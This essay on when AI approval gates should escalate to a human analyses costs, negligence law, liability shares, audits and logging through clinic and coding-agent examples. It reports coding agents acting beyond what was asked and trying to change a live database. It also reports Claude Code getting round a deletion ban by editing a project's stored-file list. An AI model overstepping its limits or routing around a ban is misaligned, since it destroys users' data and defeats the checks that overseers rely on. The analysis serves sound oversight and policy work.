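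We can't tell from either case how often an approval check fails, but the kind of mistake was foreseeable. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, many of them vague, with confirmation switched off. Depending on the agent and model, the agent hit the wrong target or went further than necessary in 56 to 68 percent of the runs in which it acted. The agents were barely more hesitant when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system. When Anthropic built auto mode, its incident log already included attempts to change a live database.

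### Expected, but not predictable

With 50 dangerous actions and a miss rate of 17 percent, at least one miss is almost certain. Nobody can predict which action the check will miss, partly because it doesn't always give the same answer. Yang and colleagues ran the check three times on the 24 forbidden actions from Claude Code's runs. It missed 13 the first time, 10 the second and 16 the third. But as with the clinic's misses, the company running the agent can foresee that there will be some, and should at least keep backups.

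A team also has to choose the right error rate to plan with. A developer who gives precise instructions about their own project might reasonably expect a rate near Anthropic's 17 percent. A team that gives vague instructions about shared servers should expect a rate closer to those in the independent tests. If that team relied on the 17 percent figure because it was in Anthropic's announcement, it was careless, since Anthropic also said there that the check shouldn't replace careful review on high-stakes systems.

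This warning doesn't free the maker of responsibility, however. Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode, so many people use it without having compared error rates or read about the most common kind of miss. Anthropic's documentation also says that auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Vague requests are a known source of misses, so Anthropic needs a good reason for that choice. An injured company could argue that the agent should at least ask whose files it may delete. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the limits are uncertain, but they didn't measure how many interruptions this would cause, so it isn't yet clear whether the benefit would justify them.

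Publishing a miss rate gives claimants evidence that the maker knew of the risk, but a maker should not be able to protect itself by never measuring one. Courts can prevent this by asking what the maker should have known. Measuring the rate need not be expensive. Running all 128 tasks in the first independent test took about six hours and cost $16.09. Designing the tasks and judging the results took more work, but the researchers have published the tasks and their code, so a maker or a large deployer could afford to repeat the test after every update.

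## Where the escalation threshold should be set, and how liability moves it

Even a company that has measured its gate's error rate has to decide how much risk to accept before the system asks a person. The best threshold depends on the cost of an error, the cost of a review and how many errors the reviewer catches. The threshold a company actually chooses also depends on who pays for the errors.

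### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an AI system is about to act on a case. The action has probability p of being a harmful mistake, which would cause a loss L. Asking a person costs c, and that person catches a share r of the mistakes.

If the system acts alone, the expected cost is pL. If it escalates, the review costs c and the reviewer still lets some mistakes through, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L. Escalating is therefore cheaper when:

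p > c/(rL)

If a mistake loses $10,000, a review costs $5 and the reviewer catches half the mistakes, the threshold is a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake. Among 1,000 cases at that risk, one is a mistake on average. Reviewing them all costs $5,000, and the even chance of preventing a $10,000 loss is also worth $5,000.

For the metformin clinic, the earlier figures were $10 for a review, $2,000 of harm from the average dangerous renewal, and a doctor who catches 60 percent of them. That gives a threshold of about 0.83 percent, well below the 2 percent the maker suggested. The woman's request had an estimated risk of 1 percent, so it should have gone to the doctor. But small changes can reverse this result. If each escalation also does $5 of harm by making a patient wait for medicine, the threshold rises to 1.25 percent, and the gate was right to act alone, given its estimate.

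### A rejection rule and a sinking barge

Chow's rule, published in 1970, is a simpler version for classifiers that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the classifier should decline whenever its chance of error is above c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c at 0.2, where the classifier should answer only if it is more than 80 percent sure. It should answer whether it is 88 or 96 percent sure, so a gate needs precise estimates only near the threshold.

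Lowering the threshold brings diminishing returns. In *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), the classifier declines more cases and makes fewer errors as the threshold falls, but each further reduction prevents fewer errors than the one before.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a similar rule, under which a language model should escalate when its confidence is below 1 − c/L. In the $10,000 example, the model would escalate whenever its chance of error is above 0.05 percent. This threshold is half the earlier one because their rule includes no loss from errors the reviewer misses. A company that uses the rule with ordinary reviewers will escalate too often.

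The formula also matches a legal test of negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the American appeals judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge owner was careless because the barge's attendant had gone ashore. Men from a tug had adjusted the mooring lines, and the barge broke loose and was holed by a tanker's propeller. Hand reasoned that an owner who fails to take precautions is negligent if the burden of taking them (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) times the injury it would then cause (L).

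For an AI system, the precaution is the review, so the burden is c. The review prevents only the part of the expected loss that the reviewer would catch, which is rpL. Failing to escalate is therefore negligent when c is less than rpL, and rearranging this inequality gives the threshold formula.

Hand also asked what an attendant on board would have achieved. He didn't blame the attendant's absence for the collision, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest about the lines. But an attendant would have noticed the leak and called nearby tugs, which had pumps, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

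Hand put no numbers into his test, and he ruled only that the barge needed an attendant during daylight working hours. He also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour. A good escalation gate likewise requires a person's attention only when the risk justifies it.

### How liability changes the deployer's choice

So far the formula has counted every loss, whoever bears it. A deployer looking after its own money counts only what it expects to pay. Suppose it bears a share a of the loss when the system acted alone, and a share b when a person approved the action. Acting then costs the deployer apL, and escalating costs it c + bp(1 − r)L. It will escalate when:

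p > c/(L(a − b(1 − r)))

If a − b(1 − r) is zero or negative, the deployer saves money by never escalating, however dangerous the case is. If a and b are both 1, the expression equals r, and the deployer chooses the same threshold as before.

Suppose a well-calibrated system handles 10,000 cases a month, with the same $10,000 loss, $5 review and 50 percent catch rate.

| Chance of error | Cases | Expected errors |
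|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 percent | 6,000 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 percent | 2,500 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 percent | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Above 0.5 percent | 500 | 10 |

The next table compares four ways of dividing the loss. The last column adds up the reviews and all remaining losses, no matter who bears them.

| Deployer's share if the system acted alone | Deployer's share if a person approved | Threshold it chooses | Cases escalated | Total cost |
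|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 0.1 percent | 1,500 | $99,500 |
| 100 percent | None | 0.05 percent | 4,000 | $103,250 |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 0.5 percent | 500 | $107,000 |
| 20 percent | 50 percent | It never escalates | 0 | $154,500 |

A deployer that pays for every error the system makes alone, but can blame the reviewer for errors in escalated cases, will send its reviewers too many cases. It also has no financial reason to care how good they are, because r drops out of the formula when b is zero. The deployer would escalate just as often to a doctor who caught no errors.

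The 20 percent shares could arise if only one injured person in five manages to claim. A deployer with these shares escalates too little because it ignores most of the harm. The metformin clinic's 2 percent threshold fits this pattern because, with the earlier figures, a clinic would choose 2 percent if it expected to bear about 42 percent of its patients' losses in either case.

The last row is the most worrying because a law meant to encourage careful review could lead a clinic to abandon it. Never escalating saves the deployer about $13,750 a month compared with the 0.1 percent threshold, but raises the total cost by $55,000. This scenario is plausible because a patient may find it much easier to prove that a doctor was careless than that a gate was defective, and a clinic is liable for the doctors it employs.

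Nobody knows the real shares in advance, partly because they depend on how juries think. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI, then again without the AI. In one example, the AI's fault was 15 percent. If the deployer absorbs all of that, its share rises from 40 to 55 percent. If that share applied whether or not a person had approved the action, the deployer's threshold would fall from 0.25 to about 0.18 percent.

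### Correcting the shares

The simplest correction is to make the deployer pay for the full loss, whether the system acted alone or a reviewer approved the action. Other ways of dividing the loss can also produce the right threshold, but only if reviewers catch a particular share of mistakes. For example, a deployer that bears half the loss when the system acts alone, and none after an approval, will set the threshold at 0.1 percent, which is right if reviewers catch half the mistakes. If they catch only 20 percent, the right threshold is 0.25 percent, but the deployer has no reason to change it.

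When many victims never claim, courts could order defendants found liable to pay more than the harm in each case. Chen and Hua studied partly autonomous products, such as self-driving cars, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024). In their model, raising liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and benefit society overall, even when it discourages research. However, the increase should apply to approved cases too. If the law raised a from 20 to 100 percent and left b at 20 percent, the threshold in the example would fall to about 0.056 percent, nearly as bad for reviewers as the flood in the second row.

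A negligence rule could also produce the right threshold, without making the deployer pay for every miss. If courts applied Hand's test accurately, a deployer would be liable only if it let the AI act alone when the risk was above 0.1 percent, so it would escalate only those cases. But people injured by the remaining misses would get no compensation. Courts would also need to know the risk, the loss and the catch rate, and few deployers have measured all three.

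### Too many questions, and too few

The catch rate can fall as a system asks more often, which weakens the case for asking. In Anthropic's study, the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. With a $10,000 loss and a $5 review, that drop would raise the best threshold from about 0.29 percent to 1 percent.

Suppose the reviewers in the monthly example catch half the mistakes when they see 1,500 cases, but only 30 percent when they see 4,000. The total cost of sending them 4,000 cases is then $131,750 instead of $103,250. Most of the increase is $25,000 of harm from additional missed mistakes in the original 1,500 cases, which needed review anyway. Each of the 2,500 extra prompts therefore adds $10 of harm to those cases, on top of its own $5 review. A deployer should measure the catch rate at its actual workload, recalculate the threshold,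 and measure again after the workload changes.

Too few questions can also be a problem. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) assumes that people become less attentive as a system needs them less often. It illustrates this with invented figures for a product such as a self-driving car, setting the user's effort at 40 for each intervention.

| AI's autonomy | How often the user must step in | Expected harm each time | Development cost | Total expected cost |
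|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60 percent of the time | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20 percent of the time | 30 | 25 | 39 |

High autonomy is best overall, even though users handle each intervention worse. A maker that owes nothing for accidents earns 11 from the low-autonomy version and 7 from the high-autonomy version, so it builds the low-autonomy one. If it must pay for all the harm, it loses 1 on the low-autonomy version and earns 1 on the high-autonomy version, so liability improves the design. But the maker could earn 2 by raising its price and selling only to the 75 percent of users who understand their own inattention, so fewer people would get the product.

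In this model, liability makes the AI ask less, the opposite of the flood of questions. The AI does no harm when it acts alone, so every accident in the model follows a human intervention. A real gate also misses cases it should escalate, which gives a liable maker a reason to have the AI ask more. The two results together suggest that a maker should pay for errors both when the AI acts alone and when it asks a human. Otherwise the maker can reduce what it owes by moving cases into whichever group costs it less.

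### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A long-standing idea in the economics of law is to put liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed a version that leaves judges less to decide than Hand's test. The court decides which party was in the best position to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. It doesn't have to decide whether a precaution was worthwhile, because that party pays for the accidents and can work out the precautions for itself.

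Many writers would hold an AI's developer liable, for much the same reasons Justice Traynor gave in the exploding bottle case. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, cites developers' control over training data, model design and safeguards. This is a convincing reason to hold the developer responsible for the quality of the gate's estimates. But the clinic chooses the drug list and its doctors' workload, and it could have asked, with almost no effort, whether the system could read hospital results.

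When several parties can each reduce the harm, freeing any of them from all liability encourages that party to do too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this point to AI agents and argues that current law gets it wrong, because it exposes the supervisor who approves the last step to liability but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares liability for the developer with liability for the operator, such as a doctor who uses AI advice. The doctor can pay to check the advice, and the developer can invest in accuracy, but the doctor can't see how much the developer invested. Operator liability gives the doctor the right incentive to check, while developer liability makes the developer invest. The paper concludes that operator liability is better only when checking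 is critical and the liability leads the operator to check. Once the technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary, liability should move to the developer.

In their model, a more accurate AI can also make things worse if it leads the doctor to stop checking too soon, and better human supervision can lead the developer to invest less. The model concerns advice that a person decides whether to follow, so it fits the requests that the clinic's AI escalates better than those the AI grants alone. When the AI grants a request alone, the doctor has nothing to check, and the argument for operator liability rests on what the clinic can do beforehand.

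Making the model provider liable doesn't always lead it to invest more in safety. In one case that *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines, the provider charges its business customers higher fees, and everyone invests as much in safety as before.

If the maker sets the threshold but the clinic pays for the reviews, the maker treats the review cost c as zero and will want to escalate any case where doing so reduces its own bill. Hoshino proves a related result in *The Price of Over-Delegation*. Developers who split work among several AI agents create more handoffs than is best for society if they bear only part of the cost of each one, such as lost context and extra auditing. A clinic can refuse to buy a system that escalates too often, but it may not discover the problem until its doctors are using the system.

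### A slightly overconfident gate

All of this assumes that the gate's estimate of the chance of error is correct. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, a condition that *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of any constant bias, whether the model is too confident or too cautious.

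Such a bias matters more when the threshold is low. Suppose a gate underestimates every risk by one percentage point. With a threshold of 0.1 percent, it escalates only when the true risk is above 1.1 percent, 11 times the intended level. The language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were often wrong about their own accuracy by far more than one point, and calculating a threshold of 0.1 percent carefully does little good for a gate with errors that large.

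### Random audits of cases rated safe

Escalated cases can't show how many dangerous ones the escalation gate let through, so the remedy is to have people review a random sample of the cases the system handled alone. If the gate lets the system act alone only when the estimated chance of a mistake is below 0.1 percent, and those estimates are well calibrated, fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases it handles alone should be mistakes, which the review can test.

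Showing that a gate's error rate is low takes a surprisingly large audit. If a gate is wrong in 1.2 percent of the cases it rates as safe, 250 random reviews of those cases still have about a 5 percent chance of finding no errors. So a clean result from 250 reviews shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1.2 percent. When an audit finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of reviews.

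| Reviews without an error | Upper limit if reviewers catch every error | Upper limit if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 6,000 | 0.05 percent | 0.1 percent |

Even if the 250 prescriptions that Utah requires in each group of drugs showed no errors, the true error rate could still be 12 times the 0.1 percent threshold. The metformin clinic's gate is wrong in one of every 300 renewals it grants alone, and 250 reviews would have a 43 percent chance of finding none of those errors.

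At 50 reviews a month, the clinic would need five years to complete 3,000. A maker with 500 clinics could complete them in a month by asking each clinic to review six. This is a strong reason to require the maker to organise the audits. But a pooled sample can hide a problem at one hospital, such as slow sharing of results, or a dangerous group of drugs, so it makes sense to sample more heavily from drugs cleared by the kidneys and report those results separately.

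The main objection to audits is cost, since most will find nothing. They also come too late for a patient who has already been harmed, though a next-day review of a 90-day metformin renewal would have left plenty of time to stop the drug. Auditors need more information than the gate had, because a doctor who rereads the same pharmacy record will usually reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Fixed bans for irreversible acts

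When the possible loss is very large, the formula gives thresholds too low to use. For a $10 million loss, a $5 review and a 50 percent catch rate, the system should act alone only if the chance of error is below one in a million. Showing that a gate is this reliable would take about three million reviews without an error. Banning the system from taking such actions alone, however confident it is, makes more sense. For example, a coding agent might always need approval to delete a live database.

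Liability alone is also weakest here, because the loss can exceed what the company could pay. Chen and Hua find that when research can reduce an AI's extreme risks, liability can't achieve full efficiency, and regulation that limits those risks can do better. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) likewise finds that a regulator should be able to ban a product without proof of harm when the expected harm is very large.

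They also warn that if bans are used more widely, a regulator that cares more about consumers than about profits will tend to be too cautious and block valuable products. They had in mind products that are hard to change after launch, such as asbestos or tobacco. A ban on one type of AI action is less drastic, because the rest of the product still works and the maker can lift the ban once it has better evidence.

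Bans have practical problems too. Every banned action an agent proposes needs a person's review, so a long list of bans wears reviewers out. An agent may also get the same result in another way, as Claude Code did when it edited a project's list of stored files instead of deleting the files. And a ban only guarantees that somebody is asked, so if the reviewer catches half the mistakes, the other half still happen. A second reviewer helps only if they catch some of the mistakes the first one misses.

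Making the action reversible is often better. If a backup cuts the loss from a wrong deletion from $10,000 to $500, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 2 percent, and the agent can work with far fewer interruptions. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) proposes that everything a company's AI does alone should have to be authorised, audited and reversible. That is a sound goal for office software, though Goujon hasn't yet tested the design. Some harms, such as kidney failure or a leaked medical record, can't be reversed.

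### Deployers who can't pay, and victims with no contract

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent losses it could never pay for. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose an error would cause $1 million of harm, but the clinic has only $100,000. If a review costs $5 and catches half of errors, the AI should escalate a case when the chance of error is above 0.001 percent. Under strict liability, the clinic can lose only a tenth of the harm, so it sets the threshold at 0.01 percent.

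A negligence rule works somewhat better here. If courts treat escalation as reasonable care, escalating frees the clinic from the whole $100,000 risk instead of half of it. The clinic would then set its threshold at 0.005 percent, which is still five times too high.

The maker could pay any damages the deployer can't afford. Obidzinski and Oytana summarise a model by the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier in which the product's user should pay for all the harm if they have enough money. If they don't, the next best option is for the manufacturer to pay the shortfall. This would suit a small clinic with a large supplier. But De Chiara and colleagues point out that the model assumes buyers can see how much the maker has invested in safety, and a clinic usually can't.

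Lawmakers could instead require insurance, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents should have to carry it or post a bond. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, shows that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it can't. An insurer would therefore need to see a clinic's error rates and threshold before setting a premium. Compulsory insurance can also keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

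Victims outside the contract need even more protection. A maker and a clinic can agree on how to split a loss, and a well-informed customer can refuse to buy a dangerous product or demand a lower price. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car had no chance to negotiate or refuse the risk. If the law gave pedestrians no claim, a and b would both be zero for their injuries, and the company would save nothing by escalating to protect them.

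Giving victims a claim for damages may not make the product safer. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2020) models a future in which all cars drive themselves. In that model, strict liability for manufacturers would leave accident risks about the same as they would be without any liability. Shavell proposes strict liability with damages paid to the state instead of the victim. That might reduce accidents, but injured people would need another source of compensation, such as a public fund.

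### Logs of every rating

Courts and insurers can use these rules only if someone has kept the evidence. For each case, the system should record the gate's estimate, the threshold, the software version, the records it consulted and whether a person saw the case. It should also record which relevant records it couldn't reach, which would have been the most useful entry in the metformin case.

In Chan's *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026), the best liability rule depends on how detailed the record is. If the record separates the AI's avoidable errors from the natural course of the disease and patients' failure to follow instructions, a court can hold the AI's provider liable for those errors alone. If the record is too coarse, the payment that deters the provider's errors also protects patients from the results of their own carelessness. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly concludes that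 courts can compare the fault of people and AI when they can reconstruct how the two worked together, but that strict liability serves victims better when that evidence is unavailable.

A maker that controls the record can also design it to favor itself. Chan calls this "algorithmic defensive design". For example, the maker might log every warning the doctor clicked through but not how many prompts the doctor had seen that day. To prevent this, regulators could specify what a log must contain, and courts could presume that any missing entries were unfavorable to the maker. *Delegation Rights* would make the agent's provider responsible for failing to keep required logs.

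Detailed logs hold sensitive information, so clinics need to limit who can see them and how long they are kept. Companies may also fear that the logs will help claimants, but this is a weaker objection because a clinic that set its threshold sensibly will often need the log to prove it.

### A named owner of the threshold

Someone has to choose the formula's figures, including the dollar value assigned to a patient's injury. If nobody has that job, the threshold may stay at the maker's default long after the reviewers' workload has changed. A named owner can recalculate the threshold whenever the audits or the catch rate change, and can explain to an injured patient why it was set at that level. Writing down the assumed loss also exposes bad assumptions. The clinic's 2 percent threshold makes sense only if the average dangerous renewal does about $833 of harm, and a medical director asked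 to approve that figure might well have objected.

The owner risks becoming another moral crumple zone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that recording a company as the owner of an AI system doesn't by itself make the company responsible for layers it can't control. The same should hold for a person who can't change the threshold, hire more reviewers or take a drug off the list.

The threshold's owner also has a conflict of interest if their employer pays for the reviews but not for the harm. Few of the clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey wanted AI companies to have the main say in setting the threshold, but a clinic that bears only a fifth of its patients' losses is not a much better judge. An outside board could set a maximum, and the threshold's owner at the clinic could choose a stricter threshold for local conditions. At the metformin clinic, the medical director could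 own the threshold, the drug list and the doctors' workload. The maker would need its own owner for the gate's calibration, which the director can test but can't repair.
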